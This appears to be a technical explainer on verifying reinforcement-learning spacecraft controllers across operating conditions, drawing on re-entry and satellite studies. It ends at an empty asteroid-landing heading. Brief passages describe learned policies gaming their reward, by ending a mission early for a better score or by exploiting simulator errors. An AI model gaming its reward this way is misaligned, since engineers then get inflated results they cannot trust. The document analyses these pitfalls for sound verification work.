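# Verifying reinforcement-learning controllers for spacecraft across plausible operating conditions

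## What a learned spacecraft controller is and what must be shown before it flies

A spacecraft controller is the software that computes how to use a vehicle's thrusters, wheels or flaps so that it points and travels as its operators intend. Engineers have usually written controllers as short sets of equations. In reinforcement learning (RL), a training program instead tries a neural network's commands on a simulated spacecraft, scores the results with a numerical reward, and repeatedly adjusts the network to increase that reward.

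A learned controller can perform well in the conditions it was trained in and fail when the real spacecraft is heavier, has a weak actuator or starts from an unusual position. Verification has to find these failures before launch, so it must cover the whole range of conditions the spacecraft may plausibly meet. Flight experience is still limited. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, call the obstacle a "trust gap" because mission owners rarely give flight time to little-tested systems. Early experiments have mostly dealt with attitude, the spacecraft's orientation. Attitude has three degrees of freedom, compared with six for full motion, and although a pointing error threatens power and communication, operators can manage it more easily than a wrong change of trajectory.

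### The control loop and the policy

Every controller, learned or not, works in a loop. Sensors such as gyroscopes, star cameras and magnetometers measure the spacecraft's motion. An estimator combines the measurements to estimate the current state, which for attitude control means the spacecraft's orientation and rate of turn. The controller compares this estimate with the desired state and computes a command. The command goes to actuators, which may be reaction wheels (discs whose change of speed turns the spacecraft the other way), magnetorquers (coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field), thrusters or, inside an atmosphere, flaps. The sensors then measure the resulting motion, and the loop repeats.

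Spacecraft run several control loops at once, in layers. An upper layer plans a path or a sequence of orientations, and a lower layer turns each of them into wheel speeds or thrust. A learned controller can work at the upper layer, issuing target orientations while a conventional controller drives the wheels, or it can command the actuators directly, with no conventional controller in between.

In RL the learned part is the policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action. Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Deep Reinforcement Learning for the real-time attitude control*, describe the procedure for a small satellite that steers with magnetorquers alone. At time step $t$ the simulator holds a state $x_t$. The policy $\pi$ produces an action $u_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from the two and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$, a number that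 is higher when the satellite behaves better. The training algorithm then changes the network so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid x_t=x\right],\qquad G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps later than the next one carries about 37% of its weight. The formula has no separate term for safety, so the designers have to include penalties for outcomes such as a collision or a tumbling satellite in the reward. The size of each penalty affects how strongly the policy is trained to avoid that outcome.

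Hobbs and colleagues note that training takes thousands to millions of simulated missions. The simulator must therefore be simple enough to run fast and detailed enough for its results to carry over to flight. Some teams first train the policy on textbook equations of motion, then refine it on a more detailed model.

### Why the network is frozen before flight

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations, develops common standards for European space projects. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) uses the term "offline learning" for a model whose parameters stay fixed once development ends. This is the usual arrangement for spacecraft. Engineers train the network on powerful computers on the ground, freeze it and load it into the flight computer, where it only computes actions.

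A frozen network is a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, so engineers can bound the time each command takes. It also returns the same output for the same input. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues count both properties as mandatory for safety-critical software. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, produces a network that outputs probabilities over actions. These probabilities repeat exactly, but the action repeats only if the flight software always picks the most probable one rather than drawing one at random.

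A frozen network can still respond to a changed vehicle. If it receives a short history of measurements instead of a single one, it can react to the slow turn of a heavier satellite. Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues report that Retagne and colleagues used such stacked observations to cope with changes in mass. Freezing does keep the control rule itself from changing, which matters because a test result applies only to the set of network parameters tested. Training is partly random, and ECSS warns that two runs on the same data can produce different models, so engineers have to test the network that will fly rather than rely on results from another one trained the same way. Converting the network for the flight computer, for example to lower-precision numbers, can alter its behaviour again, in which case engineers must test the converted version.

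Learning in orbit would undo much of this pre-flight verification. Hobbs and colleagues point out that training on board necessarily limits how much can be tested beforehand, so safety depends mostly on onboard monitors.

### Operating conditions as a vector

The properties of vehicle and surroundings that the controller cannot choose are its operating conditions. It helps to collect them in a vector

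$$c=(\text{mass},\ \text{inertia},\ \text{sensor error},\ \text{actuator health},\ \text{starting state},\ \dots)$$

Nominal conditions are the single vector $c_0$ that the designers expect. The operating envelope $\mathcal{C}$ is the stated set of vectors in which the controller must work. The ECSS handbook uses the term "operational design domain" for a similar concept, with a definition from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Conditions outside the range used in training are out-of-distribution, and may well lie inside the envelope if the training range was too narrow.

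*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into training. Each context $c$ defines a control problem with its own dynamics, reward and distribution of starting states. The policy receives only observations, not $c$. A common way to train such a policy is dynamics randomization, which draws new operating conditions for each training run so that the policy has to cope with all of them.

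Sensitivity is how much performance or safety changes when $c$ changes. For a classical controller one can often read it straight from an equation.

### A satellite whose sensitivity fits in one formula

Take a satellite that turns about a single axis, with moment of inertia $I$ (its resistance to being turned). The controller applies a torque proportional to the remaining angle error, with gain $k$, and subtracts a torque proportional to the rate of turn, with gain $d$. If $\theta$ is the angle and $\theta_{\text{cmd}}$ the commanded angle, Newton's law for rotation gives

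$$I\ddot{\theta}=k(\theta_{\text{cmd}}-\theta)-d\,\dot{\theta}$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. Its behaviour depends on the damping ratio

$$\zeta=\frac{d}{2\sqrt{kI}}$$

When $\zeta$ is below 1 the satellite swings past its target before it settles. For a sudden change of command, the overshoot as a fraction of the turn is

$$M=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^{2}}}\right)$$

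Suppose $I=10$ kg·m², $k=0.1$ N·m per radian and $d=1.4$ N·m·s per radian. Then $\zeta=0.7$ and the overshoot is about 5%. If the inertia quadruples to 40 kg·m², perhaps because the satellite has docked with another object, and the gains stay the same, $\zeta$ falls to 0.35 because it is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{I}$. The overshoot rises to about 31%. On a 30-degree turn, the satellite now overshoots by roughly 9 degrees instead of 1.4. The oscillation also takes four times as long to die out, because its decay rate is $d/(2I)$.

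An engineer who can accept an overshoot of about 16% needs $\zeta\geq 0.5$, and solving the formula for inertia gives $I\leq d^{2}/(4k\cdot 0.5^{2})=19.6$ kg·m². This covers every inertia up to that limit without simulation. The result holds only where the model is accurate, and the model leaves out the wheels' maximum torque, delays in commands, and the bending of solar panels.

### Average, probability of failure and worst case

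How well a controller works across its operating envelope can mean three things. Let $J(\pi,c)$ be the performance of policy $\pi$ in conditions $c$, where higher is better, and let $p(c)$ be the probability distribution of the conditions.

Average performance weights each condition by how likely it is:

$$\bar{J}(\pi)=\int_{\mathcal{C}}J(\pi,c)\,p(c)\,dc$$

For a finite set of equally weighted contexts, this quantity is the ordinary mean. Fabisch and colleagues aimed to maximize it in training.

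The probability of failure needs a requirement as well as a score. Let $h(\pi,c)$ equal 1 if a mission in conditions $c$ breaks the requirement and 0 if it does not:

$$P_{\text{fail}}(\pi)=\int_{\mathcal{C}}h(\pi,c)\,p(c)\,dc$$

If random sensor noise can cause a violation on one run but not on another with the same $c$, $h$ becomes the probability of a violation given $c$.

The worst case does without probabilities altogether:

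$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}J(\pi,c)$$

The average, the failure probability and the worst case can lead to different conclusions about the single-axis satellite. Suppose its inertia is equally likely to take any value from 10 to 40 kg·m², and its overshoot must not exceed 25%. The average overshoot is about 20%, which is within the limit. But about a third of the possible satellites, those with an inertia above roughly 30 kg·m², exceed the limit, and the worst one overshoots by 31%. If the designers then learn that the inertia will never exceed 30 kg·m², the probability of failure drops to zero even though the controller is unchanged. A failure probability depends on the assumed $p(c)$ as well as the controller, so it is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

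Average performance can be especially misleading for an RL controller, because training optimizes that average. A policy that scores 100 in 99% of conditions and 0 in the other 1% averages 99, so it ranks above a policy that scores 95 everywhere, even though few mission managers would choose it.

### Why a neural network has no damping formula

The classical controller above has two numbers, each with a physical meaning. Hobbs and colleagues describe typical RL networks for vehicle control as simple, with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. With six inputs and three outputs, such a network has about 1,400 to 1.3 million parameters, and no single one of them is the angle gain. The network computes its output through successive layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so its response to a small error can differ in kind from its response to a large one.

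Near a single operating point, the network behaves approximately like a linear controller. Its local slopes correspond to $k$ and $d$, so engineers can use something like the old formula to calculate a local damping ratio. The slopes change as the satellite turns away from that point. A large manoeuvre passes through many such regions, and good damping in each one does not guarantee that the whole manoeuvre succeeds. Inertia does not appear in the network. It affects the vehicle's motion, which changes the observations and therefore the next action, and this cycle repeats for thousands of steps.

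Fabisch and colleagues conclude from this that it is infeasible to formally prove a learned policy's stability and performance over the entire state space and the full range of parameters. ECSS is a little more optimistic. Its handbook describes mathematical methods that bound a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, and others that analyze the network and vehicle together as a closed loop. But ECSS cautions that such proofs become difficult even for shallow networks, can need more computing power than the training did, and should be accompanied by sampling tests. Proofs do exist for small problems with limited claims, which is consistent with both positions. A later section on docking examines what one kind of proof, the certificate, covers.

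### How engineers verify attitude and trajectory control

To verify a classical controller, engineers first linearize the equations of motion around a chosen flight condition and compute stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain, or strength, could change before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where its gain equals one. In the single-axis example, the phase margin falls from about 65 to about 38 degrees when the inertia quadruples, so the loop remains stable but can tolerate less extra lag. Where conditions change during flight, designers repeat the analysis at many points. The conventional re-entry controller that Fabisch and colleagues use for comparison is based on 21 linear models along the planned trajectory, with the gains interpolated between them.

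The next tests are corner cases, simulations that set several conditions to the extremes of their ranges at once. Ten uncertain quantities with a low and a high value each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Testing corners makes sense when performance worsens steadily as a parameter moves away from its nominal value, as overshoot does with inertia. A learned policy's performance is not guaranteed to change this way. The policy may handle both the lightest and the heaviest vehicle but fail at some mass in between, which corner tests would miss.

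A Monte Carlo campaign tests the interior of the envelope. Engineers draw $N$ condition vectors from $p(c)$, simulate a mission with each, and estimate the failure probability as the share of missions that fail. Because the method treats the controller as a black box, it works for a neural network as well as for an equation. The section on asteroid landing covers the statistics of how much a given number of successes proves. Random draws land mostly in the likely parts of the envelope, so they can miss a rare dangerous combination of conditions.

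Engineers add hardware to the tests in stages. In a processor-in-the-loop test, the control software runs on the flight computer while another computer simulates the spacecraft, which exposes errors in timing and message formats. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real flight components, such as the attitude control board and the reaction wheels, which exchange signals with the simulated spacecraft. Laboratories can also mount a mock satellite on an air bearing, a nearly frictionless joint, so that it physically turns.

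Hobbs and colleagues criticize a common practice in the traditional test sequence, which is to feed recorded data into the flight software and check that it runs correctly. This shows that the code works on the processor, but not what the controller's commands would have led to, because the recording stays the same whatever the controller does. This is a serious gap for a learned policy, since a small error can carry the vehicle into a state that training hardly covered, where the next action is worse. They therefore ask for closed-loop tests at every stage.

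Analysis on paper provides much less assurance for a neural network than for a conventional controller, so engineers have to rely more on simulations and hardware tests. Fabisch and colleagues accept this and aim for statistical evidence of safety within a strictly defined envelope. They prefer a design that keeps a conventional controller and adds a learned correction whose authority engineers can limit.

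### The simulation-to-reality gap

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, as does the policy. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in the simulator and on the real vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to dynamics missing from the model, sensor noise and actuator limits.

The gap between simulation and reality is a separate problem from variation in $c$. A simulator can vary mass and inertia over wide ranges, but if it leaves out fuel sloshing, no choice of $c$ will produce it, and even a million successful runs will not show that the controller can handle it. Dynamics randomization may still help, because a policy that works in many inaccurate simulators is more likely to work on the real spacecraft, but this needs to be tested. Training can also exploit an error in the simulator, such as a wheel that responds faster than any real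 one, so the gap may grow as the simulated score improves.

Robotics laboratories on Earth can close the gap between simulation and reality by letting the robot fail, finding out what the simulation lacked, and training again. This may not work for a spacecraft, because it may not survive the failure. Measurements from orbit are also scarce when they would be most useful. ECSS observes that real data are often unavailable because the mission has not launched, and that the remaining differences between a high-fidelity simulator and the real spacecraft are usually small but hard to quantify.

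### What the space standards ask for

ECSS issued its handbook on 15 November 2024, when no finished space standard existed for learned components. The handbook describes existing software-quality requirements as suited to deterministic control algorithms but poorly suited to learning systems. Its optional guidance is to apply the ordinary software standards as far as possible and add tests suited to machine learning. It covers software in criticality categories B, C and D and excludes category A, which includes functions on which lives depend.

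Much of the ECSS handbook's guidance applies to a learned controller with some adaptation. The handbook advises projects to define the operational design domain early, check that training and test data represent it, and examine difficult parts of it separately, so that a good overall score does not hide a weak region. It also recommends tests with out-of-distribution inputs, added noise and deliberately misleading inputs. However, the handbook concentrates on learning from collected data, so its rules for dividing a dataset (one common split is 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for a final test) have no direct counterpart when a simulator produces fresh data on demand. The nearest equivalent is to hold back a set of operating conditions, and ideally a different simulator, until training is over. The handbook's only passage on RL is short and explains the main types of algorithm and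 the choice between simulated and real environments.

ECSS's *Active Handbooks* page still listed the November 2024 edition in August 2026. A binding document may follow. ECSS (2025) charted a planned standard on machine learning software engineering, verification and validation, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, as in production, though that part of the chart dates from October 2024. ECSS (2025) dated the first revision of the general software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, to 30 April 2025. The standard for attitude and orbit control systems is from August 2013.

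NASA sets out its software engineering requirements in NPR 7150.2 and its standard for models and simulations in NASA-STD-7009. The second is especially relevant to RL because the controller is trained in a simulator, which is also the main source of evidence about it. For artificial intelligence, ECSS wrote in 2024 that other space agencies also lacked finished engineering and qualification standards, and that each project had to define its own.

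An ESA project is developing a verification framework for machine learning, which its team hopes will lead to an extended handbook and an industry-wide standard. The three trial applications are anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, camera-based navigation, and Earth observation. None of them is a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so a team that wants to fly one still has to choose its own envelope, assumed distribution of conditions and acceptable failure rate, and defend those choices to whoever approves the flight.

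## Atmospheric re-entry: a controller that is better in expected conditions and worse outside them

In atmospheric re-entry, the range of conditions tested can change which controller performs better. In a study published in August 2026, Fabisch and colleagues from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Airbus trained neural networks to steer a simulated re-entry vehicle and compared them with a conventional controller. The networks scored higher in nominal conditions but were less stable than the conventional controller when the team changed the starting attitude or the inertia. The team had to train the networks differently to correct this.

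### The vehicle and its conventional controller

The simulated 1,640 kg vehicle enters the upper atmosphere at an altitude of about 93 km and nearly 27 times the speed of sound. It steers with two flaps and four thrusters. Moving both flaps in the same direction pitches the nose up or down, moving them in opposite directions mainly rolls the vehicle, and the thrusters turn it left or right.

A guidance system sends the controller three target angles. The angle of attack is the angle in the vertical plane between the vehicle's axis and its direction of flight through the air. It starts at about 45 degrees and determines how strongly the vehicle brakes, and a large error can overload or overheat the structure. The sideslip angle is the sideways counterpart, and its target is zero. The bank angle is how far the lift tilts to one side. Banking controls the speed of descent but also pulls the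 vehicle off course, so the guidance system reverses the bank whenever the heading error passes a threshold. The simulator ends the mission as a failure if the angle of attack leaves the range from 0 to 60 degrees, the sideslip exceeds 20 degrees in either direction, or the bank exceeds 90 degrees.

At first the air is so thin that its dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming flow, is only about 54 pascals. The force on a flap is proportional to this pressure, so the same flap movement has a much larger effect lower down. Fixed gains would be too weak at the top of the atmosphere or too strong further below. The baseline, a conventional proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, therefore has twelve gains that change along the trajectory, a method called gain scheduling. Like the controller of the single-axis satellite, it responds to the angle error and its rate of change.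 It also responds to the accumulated error, to remove any lasting offset.

### Three learned designs

Fabisch and colleagues tested three ways of using a neural network:

- **RL alone.** The network replaces the baseline. Fourteen times a second it outputs changes to the flap positions and a torque for the thrusters to produce.
- **Additive hybrid.** The baseline computes its usual command, and the vehicle receives the sum of this command and the network's output.
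- **Gain-scheduling hybrid.** The network outputs twelve numbers $x$ between −6 and 6, and the software multiplies each baseline gain by $10^{x/20}$. The network can thus roughly halve or double a gain but go no further.

The limit in the gain-scheduling hybrid rules out extreme gains, but it does not guarantee good damping. In the single-axis satellite, doubling the angle gain and halving the rate gain lowers the damping ratio from 0.7 to about 0.25 and raises the overshoot from 5% to about 45%.

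All the networks observe altitude, speed, dynamic pressure, the measured and commanded angles, the rates of turn and the latest flap commands. They also receive the same error terms as a PID controller. They do not observe mass, inertia or flap speed.

The reward depends mainly on the errors $e_\alpha$, $e_\beta$ and $e_\mu$ in angle of attack, sideslip and bank:

$$c(t)=\left(\frac{e_\alpha}{2^\circ}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e_\beta}{10^\circ}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e_\mu}{10^\circ}\right)^2$$

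$$r(t)=\max\left(0.001,\;e^{-2c(t)}\right)-\text{control cost}$$

The control cost penalizes thruster use and rapid flap movement. A 2-degree error in angle of attack alone reduces the first part of the reward from 1 to about 0.14. The same error in sideslip reduces it only to about 0.92, because the formula weights a squared error in angle of attack 25 times as heavily.

The team had first tried $-c(t)$ as the reward. Every moment of flight then lowered the total score, so a policy could raise its score by leaving the safe range and ending the mission early. Making the attitude part of the reward always positive removed most of this incentive.

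### Better in nominal conditions, less stable close to them

The first experiment varied only the flight path, so that the networks would not memorize a single one, and kept mass, inertia, flap speed and starting attitude at their nominal values. The team ran each of four training algorithms ten times. MR.Q, which also learns to predict how the vehicle responds to commands, worked best. With RL alone, all ten MR.Q runs outperformed the baseline at some point in training. Training was slightly unstable, so a later version of a network was not always better than an earlier one.

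RL alone improved on the baseline mainly by reducing the larger errors. Its errors in angle of attack had a narrower spread, although the baseline kept the error very close to zero more of the time. The additive hybrid scored similarly to RL alone. The gain-scheduling hybrid had a lower peak score, but it trained more steadily and still outperformed the baseline.

The team then changed the conditions without retraining the networks. They multiplied the moments of inertia by factors from 0.7 to 1.3 and rotated the inertia tensor by up to 30 degrees either way. This tensor is the table of numbers that describes a body's resistance to turning about every axis. Rotating it simulates a vehicle whose mass is distributed off-axis, so that a turn about one axis disturbs the others. Rotating the tensor about the vertical axis had the largest effect, and the baseline performed better under that change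 than the learned controllers did.

Changes in starting attitude were even harder for the networks to handle. The team shifted each of the three angles by 1, 2, 5 and 10 degrees in both directions, and RL alone became considerably less stable than the baseline. They write that even for a small envelope around nominal conditions, "we cannot guarantee stability without explicit testing". Training had included random variations in the commands, which RL usually uses to discover better actions, but these were not enough to prepare the networks for a different starting attitude.

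With slow flaps, the order was reversed. How quickly a flap responds depends on its actuator's bandwidth $\omega_0$, nominally 30 radians per second (rad/s). Modelled as a simple lag, a flap completes about 63% of a commanded movement in $1/\omega_0$ seconds, which is 33 milliseconds at nominal bandwidth and 83 milliseconds at 12 rad/s. The controller issues a command every 71 milliseconds, so a flap at the slow end is still well short of one commanded position when the next command arrives. The baseline's performance fell sharply below 14 rad/s, whereas RL alone remained consistently more robust. Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the random variations in training helped, because the policy practised with flaps that did not move exactly as commanded. They did not test this explanation, and they add that the exact stable range cannot be guaranteed.

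Both hybrids usually performed between the baseline and RL alone. When the starting attitude was changed, the gain-scheduling hybrid was almost as reliable as the baseline. The additive hybrid lost less performance than RL alone in most of the changed conditions.

A test in nominal conditions would have ranked RL alone above the baseline and revealed none of this. One additional test would not have been enough either, because slow flaps favoured one controller and a different starting attitude favoured the other.

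### Training on many vehicles instead of one

In the second experiment, the team used dynamics randomization. The condition vector $c$ has eight numbers, which the team drew uniformly from these ranges:

| Operating condition | Numbers in $c$ | Nominal value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1 | 1,640 kg | 1,312 to 1,968 kg |
| Factors on the principal moments of inertia | 3 | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
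| Rotation of the inertia tensor | 3 | 0° | up to 10° about any axis |
| Flap actuator bandwidth | 1 | 30 rad/s | 12 to 30 rad/s |

The starting attitude also varied by up to 5 degrees in each angle. Mass in this list affects mainly the flight path, because a heavier vehicle needs more lift and the guidance system commands different angles. Its effect on rotation enters separately, through the inertia tensor

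$$I=R\,\operatorname{diag}(f_1,f_2,f_3)\,I_{\text{nominal}}\,R^{T}$$

where $f_1$ to $f_3$ are the factors and $R$ is the rotation. The formula yields a valid rigid body for most draws, but not all. The largest principal moment of a real body never exceeds the sum of the other two. With nominal moments of 492, 2,247 and 2,358 kg·m², independent factors break this rule in roughly 2% of draws. So few impossible vehicles hardly affect the result, but a team that defines an envelope should check for them.

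A policy trained on wider ranges has to handle more vehicles, so it may perform worse on each one. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) trained racing controllers for quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% randomization. The controllers trained without randomization failed on the real drones, while more randomization made the flights more robust but slower. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), a drone flew level and stable even without randomization, though it held its height less accurately. Very wide randomization significantly degraded its performance. The paper recommends randomizing mass, inertia and motor properties by 10% to 20% either way. Adjusting the reward for each level of randomization, which the researchers did not do, might have reduced the performance loss.

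The re-entry ranges for mass and moments of inertia are similar, at 20% and 10% either way, but the flap bandwidth falls to 40% of its nominal value. A spacecraft team has less freedom to choose a range than a drone team, which can crash a drone and try a different one. The spacecraft's range has to cover the vehicles that might fly, even if a narrower range would give better average tracking.

Flap bandwidth also caused trouble in training. Fabisch and colleagues compared uniform random draws with methods that choose which of 50 vehicles to train on next, and slow flaps made some of these tasks much harder than others. To ease training, they drew bandwidths only from 25 to 30 rad/s but still tested the full range. They report this restriction in their comparison of selection methods. If it also applies to the controllers trained with uniform draws, those controllers never trained on about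 70% of the tested bandwidth range. Their success at those bandwidths would then be evidence that they generalize, but it would not show what training on slow flaps achieves.

None of the selection methods outperformed uniform sampling, and a method that began with the hardest vehicles did worst. None of its three controllers completed any of the 100 test missions, yet one had a median error in angle of attack of 0.05 degrees, the same as the baseline's. A mission ends when an angle leaves its safe range, so the error statistics cover only the flight before the failure. Tracking errors are therefore misleading unless they are reported with the success rate.

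### Results for 100 test vehicles

The team drew 100 test vehicles uniformly from the ranges in the table above and flew one mission with each. They report three training runs each for RL alone and the additive hybrid. In the next table, "98th" means the 98th percentile, the error that the controller stayed below 98% of the time. Ranges cover the three runs.

| Controller | Missions completed | Angle of attack, median | Angle of attack, 98th | Sideslip, median | Sideslip, 98th | Bank, 98th |
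|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° | 0.02° | 0.57° | 2.35° |
| Additive hybrid | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.07–0.11° | 0.65–0.85° | 0.87–1.19° |
| RL alone | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° | 0.09–0.10° | 1.76–2.03° | 1.49–2.57° |

RL alone completed the most missions, and dynamics randomization clearly works within these ranges. One of the three RL-only networks completed all 100 missions, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, as the section on asteroid landing explains.

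RL alone was still worse than the baseline in sideslip, with a 98th-percentile error more than three times as large and a median error more than four times as large. The reward probably contributed, since it gives sideslip so little weight. Fabisch and colleagues chose these weights deliberately, because the angle of attack matters most for heating and braking. A mission with a strict sideslip limit would require different weights, retraining, and retesting.

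The learned controllers also used the actuators more. The median thruster command was 0.31 for the baseline, 5 to 6 for RL alone and 5 to 8 for the additive hybrid, on a scale that ends at 300. However, the largest commands were smaller for RL alone, with a 98th percentile of 51 to 73, compared with 98 for the baseline. A team would have to check whether the vehicle carries enough propellant for the constant small corrections and whether the flap motors can withstand the additional movement.

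The baseline's 21 failures depend partly on how the team sampled the vehicles. It failed particularly often with slow flaps and large rotations of the inertia tensor. Uniform sampling gives about 11% of the vehicles flaps below 14 rad/s, where the baseline becomes unstable, so slow flaps alone may account for around half of its failures. As with the single-axis satellite, a different distribution would change the result, so the baseline's 79% success rate does not predict how often a real mission would succeed.

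### How the team chose the networks to report

During training, the team saved a version of each network every 200,000 steps, or about 25 versions in a run of 5 million steps. They simulated the saved versions on 30 vehicles and kept the one with the best worst-case score rather than the best average.

Choosing among 25 versions introduces a bias, however, because some do well on the 30 selection vehicles partly by luck, and the luckiest is more likely to be chosen. A fair final test therefore needs vehicles that were not used to make the choice. Fabisch and colleagues describe the 30 only as "a smaller test set" and do not state that they are separate from the 100.

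Any overlap between the 30 vehicles and the 100 would have inflated the success rates by at most three percentage points. In the worst case, all 30 are among the 100 and the chosen network succeeded on every one of them. Its two failures then fall among the other 70 vehicles, where its success rate is 97% instead of 98%. For the additive hybrid, seven failures in 70 would mean 90% instead of 93%. Both would remain well ahead of the baseline. A mission that requires a failure rate below 1% would need the two sets of vehicles to be separate, and many more test vehicles.

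All the vehicles, including the 100 in the final test, came from the same simulator, so the results do not address the simulation-to-reality gap.

### Whether a hybrid can fall back on its baseline

Although RL alone completed more missions, Fabisch and colleagues consider the additive hybrid the most promising design. Its large errors in sideslip and bank were smaller, and it performed better in unfamiliar conditions in the first experiment. Engineers can also switch off its learned part, leaving only the conventional controller. The team argues that this baseline sets a lower limit on the hybrid's performance.

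This argument requires software that recognizes out-of-distribution conditions. The team proposes to compare in-flight observations with stored training data and to switch off the network when they differ too much. This detector would have to react early enough for the baseline to recover the vehicle from whatever attitude the network had left it in. The reported experiments compare the controllers without such a detector.

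Slow flaps expose a further difficulty. The network does not observe the flap bandwidth, so a detector that uses the same observations would notice slow flaps only once the vehicle began to move unusually. Switching to the baseline could then make matters worse, because below 14 rad/s the baseline is itself unstable. In the first experiment RL alone was the more robust controller in exactly this condition. A fallback is useful only where the conventional controller works, and engineers have to test that region too. (Faults such as a failing actuator need separate treatment, which the section on faulty satellites provides.)

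### Are learned controllers more robust than classical ones?

An engineer could object that this much testing is unfair to learned controllers, since they are often more robust than the classical ones already in use. The re-entry results partly support this objection, because the difference between 98–100% and 79% is large and RL alone handled slow flaps better even without dynamics randomization. Any requirement to test across the envelope should apply to classical controllers too.

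But the comparison was unequal because the learned controllers trained on many vehicles from ranges like those in the test, whereas the baseline's gains came from linear models along the planned trajectory. A fairer comparison would tune the baseline's twelve gains on the same random vehicles, with the same reward.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for a quadrotor with a fixed arm, whose tip had to follow a path. They found three common advantages for RL in earlier studies. Researchers had optimized the learned controller for the score used in the comparison but tuned the classical one by hand. They had trained the learned controller on the task itself but tuned the classical one on something easier, such as hovering. Some had also given only the learned controller information about the path ahead. In four earlier comparisons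 that Kunapuli and colleagues list, nobody had optimized the classical controller for the task's objective.

They then gave both controllers the same objective, practice paths and advance information. A search program adjusted the classical controller's eight gains to maximize the same reward the RL policy trained on, and most of the difference between the controllers disappeared. The classical controller had smaller errors once it had settled, while the RL policy recovered faster from a disturbance, which made it better for agile manoeuvres.

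The re-entry results follow a similar pattern. The baseline had the smallest median errors, but the learned controllers' large errors were mostly smaller than the baseline's. A quadrotor is a very different vehicle, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the effect is still a good reason to doubt that all of the 19 to 21 percentage points between RL alone and the baseline come from RL.

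The first re-entry experiment is a stronger reply to the objection because the same algorithm produced controllers that were less robust than the baseline in two respects and more robust in another. Robustness depends on the training conditions and on which change the vehicle later encounters, not on RL alone.

### One policy from 0.1 to 100,000 kg

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control* (Vedant, Allison and colleagues, 2019) made the much broader claim that a single policy could turn spacecraft of any mass from 0.1 to 100,000 kg without retraining. That range spans a factor of one million, from less than the mass of a small CubeSat to that of a space station. If only mass changed, this result would suggest that a learned controller is almost insensitive to it.

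Actuator strength changed too. For each training mission, the simulator drew the mass and the maximum torque together from a region that encloses the designs of spacecraft that have flown. Such designs generally give a heavy spacecraft strong actuators. The ratio of torque to inertia, which determines how fast a spacecraft can turn, therefore varied much less than it would have with fixed actuators. The shortest time in which a spacecraft can turn through an angle $\Theta$ and stop is

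$$t_{\min}=2\sqrt{\frac{I\,\Theta}{u_{\max}}}$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the maximum torque. If $u_{\max}$ grows in proportion to $I$, this time stays the same and the heavy spacecraft behaves like a scaled-up light one. With fixed actuators it would not. A solid cube of 1.3 kg with sides of 0.1 m has a moment of inertia of about 0.002 kg·m², and one of 100,000 kg with sides of 20 m has about 6.7 million. With the same actuators, the large cube would need some 55,000 times as long for the same turn.

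The advantage over classical control was also small. Vedant and colleagues compared their policy with quaternion rate feedback, a standard controller that responds to the attitude error and the rate of turn. The policy scored 2% higher than one such controller tuned for the whole mass range, and about the same as controllers tuned for each mass. The scores differed more, at 97 and 72 out of 100, in a separate test with reaction wheels on a satellite of around 200 kg, but that test did not cover the mass range. The simulation left out gravity, air drag and the pressure of sunlight.

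Retagne, Dauer and Waxenegger-Wilfing (2024), in *Adaptive satellite attitude control for varying masses using deep reinforcement learning*, studied what happens when the actuators stay the same. They had in mind a satellite that captures a piece of debris of unknown mass. Its reaction wheels could produce at most 0.2 N·m about each axis, while its mass varied from 10 to 1,000 kg. (They describe the 2019 policy as trained at a single mass, but Vedant and colleagues report drawing a new spacecraft for each mission.)

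Policies given only the current measurements failed on satellites lighter than 100 kg. They had learned torques that suited a satellite of about 200 kg. These torques were far too strong for a 15 kg satellite, which swung past its target, received an equally strong correction and swung back again. After ten minutes it was still 81 degrees off target. A PID controller tuned for a 300 kg satellite gave consistent results above 100 kg but also failed with light satellites.

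Giving the policy its last five observations and actions as input solved most of the problem, because it could then reduce its torque for a light satellite. At 15 kg, the final error fell from 81 to about 3 degrees. Over 1,000 simulated missions, the best such policy settled in 166 seconds on average, compared with 229 for the PID controller. The comparison was again unequal, but this time each side had an advantage. The policies had trained on the full mass range, while the PID controller had been tuned at one mass. However, the PID controller could correct its command every second, and the policies only every ten seconds. The PID controller also brought the satellite almost to rest, whereas the policies kept applying small torques after reaching the target.

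Average scores would have hidden much of the failure at low mass, because the test masses were spread evenly from 10 to 1,000 kg and only about 9% were below 100 kg. Every mission also began from the same attitude, and the mass stayed constant during each mission. A satellite's mass changes within moments when it captures debris, a case that Retagne and colleagues left to later work.

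## Landing on asteroids: what a simulation campaign can show

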